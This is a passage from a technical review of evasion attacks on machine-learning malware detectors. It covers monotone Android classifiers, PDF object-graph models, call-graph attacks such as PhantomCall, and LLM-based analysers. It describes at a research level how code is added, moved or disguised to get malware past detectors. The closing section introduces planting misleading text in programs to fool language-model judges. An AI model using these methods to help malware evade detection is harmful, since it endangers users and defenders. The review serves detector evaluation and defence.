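Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained it on apps from 2021, used apps from the first half of 2022 to adjust the settings, and measured its performance on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. They counted an app as malware if at least two of VirusTotal's antivirus products had flagged it, and about one app in ten met this definition. Every month, each detector received the correct labels of 400 new apps, usually those it had classified with the least confidence.

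The attackers could add up to 100 code fragments to a malicious app, chosen from 33,280 fragments taken from benign apps. The five attacks differed in how they chose the fragments. The table shows the average share of initially detected malware that each attack got past the detectors that lacked a monotone guarantee.

| Attack | How it chooses fragments | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Blind random | At random | 62.3% |
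| Informed random | At random, but only fragments that add a feature the detector can see | 82.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | By a search guided by the detector's responses | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | At random, but keeps a fragment only if the score falls | 89.5% |
| APG | Adds whichever fragment lowers the score most, with full knowledge of the detector | 96.4% |

None of these attacks got a malicious app past MalSets or the other monotone detectors. Software that worked as designed would always produce this result, because the attacks only added features and the proof covers every possible addition. The result confirms that the implementation is correct but adds no evidence about other kinds of attack.

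Herzog and colleagues added strings to each app's feature set instead of building the altered apps. They relied on earlier researchers' records of which strings each fragment adds. These changes are more realistic than arbitrary edits to a vector, but nobody checked whether an app with 100 added fragments still ran. This does not affect the success rates of zero against the monotone detectors, but the rates against the other detectors may be too high.

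Herzog and colleagues compare accuracy using F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that catches half of the malware and has 31% correct alarms has an F1 of about 38%. The last two columns of the next table come from a harder test, in which an attacker used APG on all malware from January 2022 onwards and the detectors could learn from the altered apps. In one version, the attacker stopped as soon as the detector accepted the app, and in the other, the attacker continued until the detector was so confident that it would not choose the app for labelling.

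| Detector | F1 without attack | Success of APG | F1, attacker stops early | F1, attacker continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| MalSets without the monotone layer | 48.1% | 96.5% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| DRMD (neural network) | 43.6% | 100% | 32.3% | 34.1% |
| Random forest | 38.3% | 100% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| RAMDA (neural network) | 36.3% | 64.4% | 25.2% | 25.8% |
| MonoGBT (monotone decision trees) | 23.9% | 0% | 23.9% | 23.9% |

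MalSets was much more accurate than MonoGBT, which follows Incer and colleagues' approach. Without attacks, it also had a higher F1 than ten of the twelve existing detectors tested, although its lead over the random forest was well within the variation between training runs. However, removing the monotone layer, which provides the guarantee, raised F1 by almost 10 points, so the guarantee reduced the design's F1 by about a fifth.

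In the harder test, the guarantee seemed less important when the attacker stopped early. In that case, the version without the monotone layer recovered to within 2 points of MalSets just by learning from the attacks. It was 8 points behind when the attacker took care to avoid the analysts' attention.

MalSets did better than MonoGBT partly because it reads all the strings. If a benign app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector must give the benign app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the benign app. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affected 32% of the malware when detectors used the fixed list of 10,000 strings, but only 3% when they used all strings. More detailed features can therefore make a monotone detector more accurate even if they are no harder to change.

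### When attackers remove or move the evidence

The guarantee for MalSets covers only additions, not removal or obfuscation. Herzog and colleagues call it an open problem to remove signs of malice from an app without breaking it, so Android attackers may find this difficult in practice. It was not difficult for PDFs, where EvadeML deleted typical signs of a script and the script still ran. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that a test of their approach on PDFs would have to account for such deletions.

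Chen and colleagues also trained monotone classifiers on their PDFs. One with 100 decision trees withstood any number of insertions for 99.04% of the malicious test files, but it withstood deletions within one branch for only 7.67%, compared with 90.25% for the ordinary network. A monotone classifier can react only to content that is present, whereas an ordinary one can also treat missing content, such as metadata, as suspicious, so it may still flag a file after the exploit is deleted. The 7.67% figure exaggerates the danger, because many of these deletions would also disable the malware.

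In an adaptive attack, Chen and colleagues gave EvadeML a new mutation that moves a script from one trigger to another, for example from /Root/OpenAction/JS to an action attached to a page. This removes the old path, but the script still runs. A single move reduced the monotone classifier's evasion robustness to 29.7%, and the attack eventually got every file past the classifier with changes to no more than ten features.

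Moving the script did not help attackers evade the network with verified protection for one branch. Chen and colleagues say that its training covers the move, because a move is a deletion and an insertion. But the guarantee covers either a deletion or an insertion, not both in the same file, so the network's resistance to the move is an experimental result.

Verified training can make a classifier withstand some deletions without anyone knowing which parts of the file the attack needs. The classifier has to keep flagging a file after any one branch is deleted, even if that branch contains the exploit. It must therefore rely on several signs in different parts of the file, some of which may only reflect the habits of malware authors. EvadeML could evade the classifier by changing enough of these signs at once.

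A monotonic classifier does not need semantic features to resist attackers who can only add content. If attackers can also remove or disguise content, the classifier needs features that they cannot lower. This requirement is weaker than the one Xu and colleagues set, because attackers may raise such features freely, but finding them still requires knowing what the malware needs. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features of Windows programs, such as the number of imported functions, that are hard to lower without the source code. Their guarantee therefore does not cover the malware's author, who has that code.

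A defender could merge the different PDF triggers into one feature, as Incer and colleagues did for libraries. The feature would be 1 if any of these triggers leads to a script, so moving the script between them would have no effect. The defender would have to know every trigger, and Chen and colleagues' list of four omits the XFA forms where Šrndić and Laskov had also found scripts. The feature would also be 1 for harmless documents with scripts, so the classifier would need other evidence to tell them from malware.

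That evidence could come from running the file. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes a monotone classifier for execution logs, which record what a program does as it runs. Additional lines in the log can only raise the probability that the classifier assigns to malware, so harmless activity cannot hide a malicious action already in the log. But an attacker could still replace one system call with an equivalent one, as in the CreateFile example, unless the features treat the two calls alike.

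## Experiments on PDF object graphs

Monotone and verified classifiers keep simple features and limit what an attacker can gain by changing them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, changed the features instead. They argue that Tong and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, improved how PDF classifiers are trained but kept the old features, which attackers already knew how to manipulate. They tried to build a classifier on the deeper features that Xu and colleagues had recommended.

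The method borrows the control flow graph from the analysis of executable programs. Liu and colleagues treat each PDF object as a block of code and each reference from one object to another as a link between blocks. The classifier works in five steps:

1. A parser called Poir repairs format errors and reads the file's objects.
2. Poir translates each object into lines of a simple language that resembles assembly code, the readable form of a processor's instructions.
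3. A language model converts each object's lines into an embedding.
4. The program links the objects according to their references. The result is the object reference graph.
5. A graph neural network, a type of network that takes a graph as input, classifies the file.

A PDF object graph is only partly comparable to a program's control flow graph. A link in a control flow graph means that one block can run after another, but many references in a PDF only point to a font or a page, and few lead to anything that runs.

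### A five-object example

Liu and colleagues illustrate the translation with a malicious PDF of five objects. Object 1 is the catalog, object 4 sets the size of a page, and object 5 is a stream with a script that runs when the document opens. Each line of the translation gives the object's number and version, the name of an entry, the type of its value, and the value. If one dictionary contains another, Poir joins their names into a path.

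Before the language model processes these lines, the program shortens each one to a token that keeps only the name and the type. Dropping the values keeps the vocabulary small, because there are so many different ones. The table shows some of the lines.

| Translated line | Token |
|---|---|
| 1-0, /OpenAction, dictionary, (blank) | OpenAction_dict |
| 1-0, /OpenAction/S, name, /JavaScript | OpenAction/S_name |
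| 1-0, /OpenAction/JS, reference, 5-0 | OpenAction/JS_ref |
| 4-0, /MediaBox, list of numbers, [0,0,612,792] | MediaBox_num_list |
| 5-0, (blank), stream, (blank) | a stream marker |

The reference in the third line becomes the link from object 1 to object 5.

Poir stores the contents of streams in a separate file, so the language model never receives the script itself. An exploit and a harmless script in object 5 could therefore produce the same tokens and links, and so the same score. These features, which Liu and colleagues call semantic, describe how the parts of a document fit together. Like Tong and colleagues' conserved features, they show how a script starts but not what it does.

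Files that behave identically can also have different graphs. In the minimal PDF that Xu and colleagues drew, the script is a string inside object 1, which gives the token OpenAction/JS_str and no link. Moving the same script to a separate stream changes the token to OpenAction/JS_ref and adds an object and a link. Liu and colleagues consider this difference useful to the classifier, because simple scripts in benign PDFs may be strings, while complex malicious ones are typically in streams. However, putting scripts in streams may be just another habit of malware authors, like leaving out fonts.

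### How the network classifies the graph

BERT was the language model that worked best. Liu and colleagues trained it on PDF tokens to predict hidden tokens from the rest of an object, and to predict whether one object referred to another. Neither task uses labels, so BERT learns what PDF objects usually look like, not which ones are malicious. After training, it converts each object into a list of 512 numbers.

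The graph neural network, trained on labelled files, combines each object's numbers with those of its neighbours. If $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of object $v$ after $k$ layers and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, the next layer computes

$$h_v^{(k+1)} = \text{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k)} + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} h_u^{(k)}\Big),$$

where MLP is a small neural network and $\epsilon^{(k)}$ is a learned number that sets how much weight the object's own vector gets. In the example, object 5's tokens show only that it is a stream, like many harmless objects. Combining its vector with object 1's lets the network recognise a stream attached to an opening action. With two layers, an object's vector can reflect objects up to two references away.

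This design has no monotone guarantee. Added objects change the sums, and nothing prevents them from lowering the malware score.

### When parsers and PDF readers disagree

A classifier can only analyse the objects its parser finds, and the parser may interpret a file differently from the victim's PDF reader. *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) showed that such differences let even simple, easily detectable viruses evade detection.

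In *Extract Me If You Can*, Carmony, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured how often common tools miss scripts in PDFs. They modified Adobe Reader to record every script it runs when a file opens, then compared its results with those of four tools on 163,306 files from VirusTotal. Three of the tools extract scripts, and the fourth, PDFiD, only looks for keywords. The modified Adobe Reader 11 found scripts in 1,443 malicious files. On average, the tools found no script in 22.5% of these, but jsunpack-n missed only 11 files, while the other three each missed about 30%.

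Carmony and colleagues traced the failures to four causes:

- Programming errors, such as mishandling comments that the PDF standard says to ignore.
- Wrong assumptions. For example, two tools tried to decrypt any document that contained encryption settings, even if a later revision of the document had stopped using them.
- Missing support for parts of the format, such as XFA forms or newer encryption methods.
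- Ambiguities, where the standard gives no clear answer or Adobe Reader accepts files that break the rules.

They then disguised a working malicious PDF in ways that exploited these weaknesses. At first, 30 of 55 antivirus products on VirusTotal detected it, but after they combined several disguises, none of 57 did.

PDFrate coped better with the disguises, even though its features are shallower. Its three models, trained on different data, had rated the original file between 86% and 91% likely to be malicious, and still rated the disguised file between 66% and 82%. PDFrate never tries to read the script, so hiding the script made less difference. Deeper features need more parsing, which gives attackers more places to create a disagreement. (PDFrate failed when Carmony and colleagues also put the payload in a benign tax form. Two of its models then rated the file as less suspicious than the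 original form.)

Liu and colleagues wrote Poir to handle malformed files. They identified three common errors in malicious PDFs, which Poir repairs as follows:

- If a string has no closing bracket, often because it contains long malicious code, Poir adds the bracket and any missing end-of-object markers.
- If a reference points to an object that doesn't exist, Poir creates an empty object with that number.
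- If an entry lacks its name or value, Poir fills the gap with a null value, and it closes unfinished lists and dictionaries.

Poir can also scan the file from start to end if the cross-reference table is damaged. In a test on both of Liu and colleagues' datasets, it never stopped early, while six other parsers each stopped early on 238 to 5,971 files. Poppler, which Hidost uses, stopped early on 632.

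This test shows that Poir always finishes, but not that it interprets the files correctly. A program that returned an empty graph for every file would also produce no errors. If a string has no closing bracket, for instance, the parser may end it at a different point than Adobe Reader does. A comparison with Adobe Reader, like the one Carmony and colleagues made, would be a better test, but Liu and colleagues did not run one.

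An attacker can also disguise a name by writing some of its letters as numerical codes. Poir keeps the disguised spelling so that the language model can learn it. But each of the ten letters in /OpenAction can be plain or coded, which gives at least 1,024 spellings, and the model can learn only those in its training files. Decoding the names first, as a PDF reader does, would remove the problem.

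Carmony and colleagues warn that no improved parser can be guaranteed to match Adobe Reader, and that even a perfect match would hold for only one version. Versions 9 and 11 differed on 349 files, mostly because one version lacked features that the other supported. Carmony and colleagues therefore suggest using the reader itself as the parser. Doing so raised the detection rate of an existing script classifier, PJScan, from 68% to 96%, but took about four seconds per file instead of a twentieth of a second. Disagreements between parsers and readers remain common. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, a study of documents given to language models rather than of malware, Liu and Ming (2026) found 25 ways to make the text that software extracts from a PDF differ from the visible page, each of which worked on at least one of 16 systems.

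### Accuracy on old and new files

Liu and colleagues trained the graph classifier on 70% of Contagio, which has about 9,000 benign and 11,000 malicious PDFs, and tested it on the other 30%. They also tested it on an extended set of newer files, about 24,000 benign and 21,000 malicious. For comparison, they ran the trained models released by Tong and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Each false positive rate in the table is 100% minus the share of benign files that Liu and colleagues report as correctly classified.

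| Classifier | Accuracy, Contagio | False positives, Contagio | Accuracy, extended set | False positives, extended set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object graph, BERT trained on both sets | 99.93% | 0.07% | 96.62% | 4.77% |
| Object graph, BERT trained on Contagio only | 99.90% | 0.11% | 94.40% | 8.60% |
| Tong and colleagues | 97.58% | 4.96% | 92.04% | 12.59% |
| Chen and colleagues | 99.15% | 1.89% | 85.15% | 25.28% |

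Liu and colleagues emphasise the false positive rate of 0.07% and say that earlier robust classifiers raise 71 times as many false alarms. That ratio holds only for Tong and colleagues' classifier on Contagio, and 0.07% is only about two of some 2,700 benign test files. On the extended set, the object graph classifier wrongly flagged more than 1,100 benign files, and the ratio fell to less than 3.

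The comparison also depends on the threshold. Tong and colleagues' classifier still ranked malicious files above benign ones 99.8% of the time in Liu and colleagues' test, so a stricter threshold might have avoided many false alarms but missed some malware.

The best result on the extended set also benefited from BERT's training data, in which Liu and colleagues included the extended files without labels. The graph classifier was not trained on those files' labels, but BERT had learned from many of the files later used to test the classifier. The version with BERT trained only on Contagio is a fairer guide to performance on unfamiliar files. It was still more accurate than both earlier classifiers, but its false positive rate of 8.60% would be far too high for a mail filter. The rate on ordinary email might be lower, because some of the benign files came from unusual sources, including a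 PDF Association collection described as "stressful".

### Which attacks targeted the object graph

Liu and colleagues tested the classifier against four attacks. The table shows the results for the version with BERT trained on both sets.

| Attack | Origin | What it changes | What the attacker sees | Working PDFs | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradArgmax | Graph classification, adapted | Links | The model's gradients | No | 98% |
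| GeneticAlg | Graph classification, adapted | Links and objects | The score | No | 99% |
| Random noise | Classification of graph nodes, adapted | Embeddings | The verdict | No | 100% |
| Reverse mimicry | Older PDF classifiers, carried over | The file | Nothing | Yes | 100% |

GradArgmax and GeneticAlg do adapt to the object graph. GradArgmax uses gradients to estimate how adding or removing each link would change the classifier's output. GeneticAlg keeps the altered graphs that do best against the classifier and alters them further. But both are feature-space attacks, so they can cut the link between the catalog and the script, which would disable the malware. GradArgmax also changes links without changing the objects' embeddings. This is unrealistic because a new reference in a PDF needs a dictionary entry, which adds a token.

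The random noise attack adds random numbers to the embeddings of the objects with the most links. It tests whether the classifier tolerates small errors, but the noise does not target a weakness, and the resulting embeddings may not correspond to any PDF.

Reverse mimicry is the only one of the four attacks that produces working malware. Liu and colleagues started from 500 seed files and checked the results in a sandbox. Their claim of 100% robustness to "the most powerful realizable" attacks is based on this attack alone, which dates from 2013 and does not adapt to the classifier.

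Even so, most versions of the object graph classifier did badly against it.

| Version | Accuracy, Contagio | Robustness to reverse mimicry |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on both sets | 99.93% | 100% |
| The same, without the graph | 99.92% | 0% |
| BERT trained on Contagio only | 99.90% | 42% |
| The same, with raw object text instead of the translation | 99.48% | 0% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3 | 99.99% | 32% |
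| CodeT5, a language model for program code | 99.89% | 0% |

For the version without the graph, Liu and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all objects and gave the result to an ordinary neural network. Accuracy hardly changed, but robustness fell from 100% to 0%. One likely reason is that a script object in a document of 200 objects contributes only 0.5% of the average. The links between objects seem to help the classifier detect a small malicious part in a large benign document.

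The graph alone did not ensure robustness, which also depended heavily on how the language model represented the objects. The versions with text-embedding-3 and CodeT5 used the same translation and the same kind of graph network, yet 68% and 100% of the reverse-mimicry files, respectively, evaded them. Accuracy on ordinary files did not reveal this weakness, since text-embedding-3 gave the highest accuracy on both datasets.

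### What 100% robustness means without adaptation

The classifier detected all 500 files that one fixed procedure had produced. If the files all worked and were independent, the same procedure would probably evade the classifier with fewer than about 0.6% of similar files. The result is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against an attacker who changes the procedure after seeing which files are detected.

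Such an attacker could, for example, store the script differently, rearrange the objects around it or add benign ones, and keep the changes that lower the score. EvadeML automates part of this, and its mutations can change the object graph, but Liu and colleagues do not report any tests with EvadeML.

Some of the same researchers did use an adaptive attack on another detector. In *VAPD*, Liu, Ming and colleagues trained a neural network on benign PDFs only, so that it learned to compress and reconstruct their structural paths. The detector flags any new file that the network reconstructs poorly. An adaptive version of EvadeML evaded this detector with 6.01% of the files, compared with more than 50% for Chen and colleagues' classifier. Their public code, *VAPD* (2025), already included the adaptive attack in April 2025. VAPD has passed a harder test than the object graph has, even though it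 relies on structural paths, which Liu and colleagues consider too fragile in the object graph paper.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the object graph classifier or an attack on it. *PDFInspect* (2026) describes a later detector that also uses graphs but derives them from the document's text. Other researchers could attack the classifier using the code and processed graphs that *PDFObj2Vec* (2025) provides, but they would also need the original PDFs to make the attack realizable.

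## Attack experiments on program graphs and language models

Liu and colleagues took the idea of an object graph from the analysis of executable programs, where graph-based detectors have faced attacks designed for them. Program graphs are also closer to what Xu and colleagues had in mind, because they describe the code itself.

### Why program graphs looked hard to change

A function call graph has one node for each function in a program and a link wherever one function calls another. A control flow graph describes the inside of a single function. Its nodes are basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that execute from start to finish without branching in the middle.

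In *MalGraph* (2022), Ling, Wu and colleagues combined both kinds of graph in a detector for Windows programs. They argued that most detectors rely on surface features. For example, appending random bytes to a file can fool a detector that reads raw bytes, but it leaves both graphs unchanged. They concluded that an attacker cannot easily modify the graphs without affecting the program's functionality.

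MalGraph describes each basic block by 11 counts, such as its numbers of calls and arithmetic instructions. A graph neural network turns each function's control flow graph into a list of numbers. Functions that belong to Windows or a standard library get their numbers from their names instead. A second network passes information along the function call graph, and the detector takes the highest value at each position across the lists. A final network turns these maxima into a malware score.

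On ordinary files, MalGraph detected 96.45% of the malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At the same rate, EMBER, a classifier with more than 2,000 hand-designed features, detected 83.53%.

Ling and colleagues tested robustness with an attack from a 2020 competition. The attack alters Windows files in ways meant to keep them working. With up to 50 attempts per file, it got 9.2% of the malware past MalGraph when they set the detector to a false positive rate of 1%. At a rate of 0.1%, where a file needs a higher score to count as malicious, the attack succeeded on 24.1%. It got at least 86.5% of the malware past each of the other detectors.

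The test is weaker evidence for graphs than it appears. MAGIC, another detector in the test, also reads control flow graphs, and the attack got 93.0% of the malware past it, so using a graph was not enough on its own. The attack was also general and not aimed at graphs. Ling and colleagues suspect that MalGraph did well because the attack changed only a small part of its input. An attacker who knew about MalGraph would change the graph itself.

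### A program with three functions

A malicious program might have three functions, Main, Decode and Send. Main calls Decode to unpack hidden data, then calls Send to transmit it. The function call graph would have three nodes and two links, from Main to Decode and from Main to Send.

Now suppose the attacker adds a function called Idle, which changes a value and immediately changes it back, and has Main call it after Decode. The program still decodes and transmits the same data, but its call graph has four nodes and three links. The attacker can also split one of Main's basic blocks in two by inserting a jump from the first half to the second. This changes the control flow graph but not what the program does.

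Deleting the link from Main to Decode would be harder, because the program needs that call. But the attacker can surround the link with as much other structure as he likes. Whether this helps him evade detection depends on how the detector combines the nodes.

Suppose a detector scores each function by how much it resembles malware, and flags a program if the average score is at least 0.5. Main scores 0.3, and Decode and Send score 0.9 each, so the average is 0.7. If Idle scores 0.1, adding it lowers the average to 0.55, and adding a second copy lowers it to 0.46. The detector now classifies the program as benign, although Decode and Send are still there and still score 0.9. A program with 300 functions and an average of 0.7 would need 151 copies of Idle to fall below 0.5.

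MalGraph takes the maximum over all functions, not the average, and adding Idle can't lower the highest of these numbers. But it averages at an earlier step, when information passes along the call graph. If $z_k^{(t)}$ is the list of numbers for function $k$ after $t$ layers and $N(k)$ is the set of its neighbours, then

$$z_k^{(t)} = \sigma\Big(W_1 z_k^{(t-1)} + \frac{1}{|N(k)|}\sum_{j \in N(k)} W_2 z_j^{(t-1)}\Big),$$

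where $W_1$ and $W_2$ contain learned weights and $\sigma$ is a fixed function. In the example, Main's neighbours have an average of 0.9. Two copies of Idle lower this to 0.5, which weakens the evidence that Main calls two suspicious functions. MalGraph's last step also has no restriction to non-negative weights, so a higher maximum at some position can lower the malware score. MalSets avoids both problems, because it processes each feature separately and its final layer cannot subtract.

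### MalGuise and PhantomCall

Ling was also first author on the paper that introduced MalGuise, a 2024 attack that edits the control flow graphs of working Windows programs. MalGuise picks a call in the program, splits the block that contains it, and fills the gap with instructions that have no lasting effect. A tree search uses the detector's score to choose the calls and the filler.

*PhantomCall* (2026) extends this attack to the function call graph. It also reroutes existing calls, but at each one it adds functions like Idle, which run and return without any lasting effect. The attacker sees the detector's score but doesn't need to know how the detector works. The simplest version tries several kinds of filler function at a randomly chosen call and keeps the one that lowers the score most. If the detector still classifies the program as malicious, the attack moves on to another call.

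The researchers behind PhantomCall ran both attacks on malware from 2025 against three detectors:

- MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes;
- MalGraph, which reads both kinds of graph;
- SAFE+GNN, which reads only the function call graph and averages over all functions.

They also included SRL, an older feature-space attack that adds instructions to the blocks of a control flow graph without producing a program. They rebuilt SRL themselves because its author did not reply. The table shows the share of initially detected malware that each attack got past each detector. PhantomCall's figures are for its simplest version.

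| Detector | False positive rate | SRL | MalGuise | PhantomCall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.1% | – | 100% | 100% |
| MalConv | 1% | – | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| MalGraph | 0.1% | 51.8% | 91.1% | 96.8% |
| MalGraph | 1% | 30.1% | 82.2% | 96.9% |
| SAFE+GNN | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 97.4% |
| SAFE+GNN | 1% | 0% | 0.9% | 85.0% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the earlier competition attack succeeded against MalGraph on 9.2% of files, and PhantomCall succeeded on 96.9%. The two tests used different malware and differently trained copies of MalGraph, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap is so large that the competition attack's low success rate can't have been due to a general difficulty in changing graphs.

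PhantomCall usually needed few changes to evade MalGraph. For most files, it rerouted a single call and added one to three functions, and the added code typically made up less than half a percent of the program. One version of the attack succeeded on 94.3% of files at the 1% setting, and it still succeeded on 84.1% when the researchers rerouted calls without adding functions.

SAFE+GNN was almost immune to MalGuise, which changes the inside of functions but adds none. PhantomCall succeeded on only 3.8% of a smaller test set when it added one to three functions at each call, but its success rate reached 84.2% when it added 2,500 to 3,500. This is as expected for a detector that averages across functions, since the new functions have to outweigh all the original ones. The successful files were typically 16.5% larger at the 1% setting.

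Against SAFE+GNN, the attack worked best with tiny dummy functions of about five bytes. Longer, more realistic ones, with the usual opening and closing instructions, reduced its success on the smaller test set from 84.2% to 17.2%. Part of the drop occurred because fewer functions fit, but the researchers found that the functions' content also made a difference. The detector had apparently learned that many trivial functions suggest a benign program, and the number of such functions is a surface feature even if it comes from a graph.

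The results for MalConv have no bearing on graphs, because MalConv does not take graphs as input. The attack adds bytes to the file, which was evidently enough to evade MalConv.

### Checking that the programs still work

*PhantomCall* adapts a sandbox test from MalGuise. The researchers ran each original program twice and the altered version once, recording the sequence of calls to Windows functions each time. They measured the distance between two sequences as the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. An altered program passed if its distance from the original was below a threshold.

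Malware can behave a little differently each time it runs, so the researchers set the threshold above 99.5% of the distances between the two runs of each original. By this standard, between 86% and 97% of the evasive programs kept their behaviour, depending on the detector and setting. For MalGraph at the 1% setting, 93% did, so roughly 90% of the malware would both evade the detector and still work.

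That estimate may be slightly generous. The least consistent programs in a group set the threshold for the whole group, so a program that normally behaves identically on every run could change quite a lot and still pass. The test also excluded programs that made fewer than 20 Windows calls, and the attack as a whole excluded packed programs.

Of 1,706 altered programs, 147 failed. The most common reason in the MalConv and MalGraph tests was that the malware stored extra data at the end of its file and looked for it at a fixed position. Adding code moved the data, so the malware could no longer find it. A change can therefore break an attack even if it leaves the original instructions untouched.

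### What retraining and simple rules recovered

The researchers retrained each detector on 300 altered malicious programs and 300 benign ones, then attacked it again at a false positive rate of 1%. PhantomCall's success rate fell from 99.9% to 81.0% for MalConv, from 97.1% to 82.7% for MalGraph, and from 85.0% to 26.3% for SAFE+GNN. This adversarial retraining used only one small batch of examples, whereas Tong and colleagues ran up to 220 rounds for their PDF classifiers, so more retraining might lower the attack's success rate further.

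They also tried simple rules that look for traces of the attack. PhantomCall puts its code in a new section of the file, and by default the functions it adds never call one another. In the linked version of the attack, some of them do. The table shows how often each rule flagged altered malware and ordinary benign programs.

| Rule | Default attack | Linked version | Benign programs |
|---|---|---|---|
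| Code outside the usual section | 100% | 100% | 9.5% |
| Such a section, containing only functions that call nothing | 99.9% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| Unusually large file | 25.0% | 24.1% | 11.3% |
| Any of the three | 100% | 100% | 17.4% |

The second rule works very well if the attacker doesn't know about it. *PhantomCall* presents the linked version as a simple way to evade the rule without adding to the file's size. However, at the 1% setting, linking the functions reduced the attack's success against MalGraph from 94.3% to 88.8%, and against SAFE+GNN from 85.0% to 50.7%. A rule that attackers can evade may still be worthwhile if evading it makes them easier to catch in another way. The researchers tested the rules and the retraining separately, so the effect of using both is unknown.

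A more direct defence would be to delete code that has no effect and then build the graph. Tools can do this for functions as simple as PhantomCall's but, by Rice's theorem, not for every function. The researchers list it as an open problem.

### A transformer that reads the graph as text

In *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs*, Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta (2026) attacked a detector based on RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to classify Windows programs. Because RoBERTa takes text as input, the detector traverses a program's graph and lists the function names it reaches. Despite the paper's title, the graph records calls between functions, not the blocks of code inside them. The larger of the two datasets had 94,123 malicious and 54,154 benign programs.

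The attacker in this experiment has full access to the model and uses integrated gradients, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output, to find the function names that contributed most to the program being classified as malicious. The attacker replaces these with invented names of external functions and repeats the process until the model no longer classifies the program as malicious. Wheeler and colleagues report that this reliably caused misclassification, even when the model was highly accurate on ordinary files.

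The attack changes the graph that the detector reads but not the program itself. In a working program, replacing a call to Send with a call to an invented function would stop the data from being sent, unless the invented function eventually called Send. Wheeler and colleagues discuss how an attacker could make these changes in a real program, but their experiment is a feature-space attack. The experiment still shows how much this detector relied on function names, which are weak evidence of what a function does and which the malware's writer can often choose.

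### Android apps and the cost of an attack

Pierazzi and colleagues applied their formal constraints on realizable attacks to Android malware. Their attack copies pieces of code and their dependencies from benign apps and inserts them into a malicious app. It puts each piece behind a condition that is always false but that analysis tools can't easily recognise as false. The copied code never runs, so the malware behaves as before, but a detector that reads the app's contents finds the features of a benign app.

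They tested the attack against Drebin, a linear classifier whose yes-or-no features record things like an app's permissions and the system functions it calls. They also tested a hardened version that spreads its weight over more features, so that an attacker has to change more of them. With full knowledge of the classifier, the attack evaded both, taking only a few minutes per app on average. The hardened version made attackers add more code, but they could copy that code with little effort.

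Heng Li, Zhang Cheng and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to Android detectors that use function call graphs. Their attack adds calls that never run. According to *PhantomCall*, earlier attacks on call graphs added either calls of this kind or trivially simple functions. A defender who identifies calls that never run can remove them without affecting the app. PhantomCall's functions do run, so a defender would have to show that they achieve nothing.

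Code transplantation only adds features, so MalSets and other monotone detectors withstand it. PhantomCall is harder to classify as purely additive because, besides adding functions, it moves an existing call into the new code. A detector might no longer link the original caller to the function it calls. A monotone graph detector would need features that stay the same when a call moves.

All these attacks need a way of choosing what to add, and language models have made this choice more efficient. In *LAMLAD* (2025), an attack on Android detectors, language models select the feature changes. The attack succeeded on up to 97% of the malware and needed about three attempts per app, while EvadeML could try around a thousand variants of a PDF before stopping. The two attacks target different kinds of file and detector, but a language model plausibly needs fewer attempts because it has already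 learned which features ordinary apps have, whereas EvadeML relies on trial and error.

LAMLAD's result applies to Drebin-style features, which researchers already knew to be easy to manipulate, so it doesn't show that language models can find a way around features that an attack depends on. But it weakens the argument that attacks are impractical or easy to notice because they need hundreds of queries, since three submissions of an app would hardly stand out.

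### Language models that reconstruct behaviour

Defenders can use language models too. A model that infers what code is for comes closer to "higher-level semantic analysis" than anything Xu and colleagues could have built in 2016. *Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Android.

The motivating example is a real malicious app. One part receives incoming text messages, extracts the sender and the text, and puts them in a queue. Later, Android runs a background task that sends the queue's contents to a server. Neither part is malicious on its own, since many apps read messages and most use the network. The function call graph has no path between the two parts because the app hands the data to the operating system in between. To see that the app steals messages, an analyst has to understand what both parts do and how they fit together.

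Malaika divides this work among several language-model agents. Ordinary program analysis first finds functions that use sensitive system features or contain suspicious text, and ranks them by how many of these clues they have. An agent called the Explorer examines one of these functions, requests summaries of related code as needed, and proposes an explanation. It also compares each behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. A Reviewer checks whether the code supports the explanation and sends it back if the evidence is insufficient. Another agent turns the accepted findings into a report.

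Qian and colleagues tested Malaika on 255 apps, mainly with the model DeepSeek-V3.2. It detected 93.1% of the 230 malicious apps. They also report a score of 96% for avoiding false positives, which would mean one false alarm among the 25 benign apps. Twenty-five apps are far too few to measure a false positive rate. In a test on 20 malicious apps, they compared the techniques Malaika reported with those documented for each app's malware family. About 68% of the reported techniques were documented, but Malaika found only about a quarter of the documented ones.

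When the researchers removed the program analysis tools and let the model browse the code freely, the number of wrongly reported techniques rose from 37 to 121. The model tended to infer behaviour from superficial signs, such as an app's permissions, which show only what the app could do. Language models can evidently also rely on surface features, even when the relevant code is available to them.

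Qian and colleagues did not test Malaika against an attacker who tries to mislead it, but its design suggests some ways an attack might work. Malaika selects functions to examine based on sensitive system calls and suspicious text, so malicious code without such clues might never reach the Explorer. It also doesn't run the app, so it may miss code that the app downloads later. The model might also treat the transplanted code of Pierazzi and colleagues as part of what the app does, since the code's disguise is meant to hide that it never runs.

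### A false explanation inside a program

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) attacked language models that judge programs. A tool first summarises a file by extracting information such as its sections, the system functions it uses and any readable text. A language model then reads the summary and labels the file malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign. The attacker controls parts of the summary because he decides what text his program contains.

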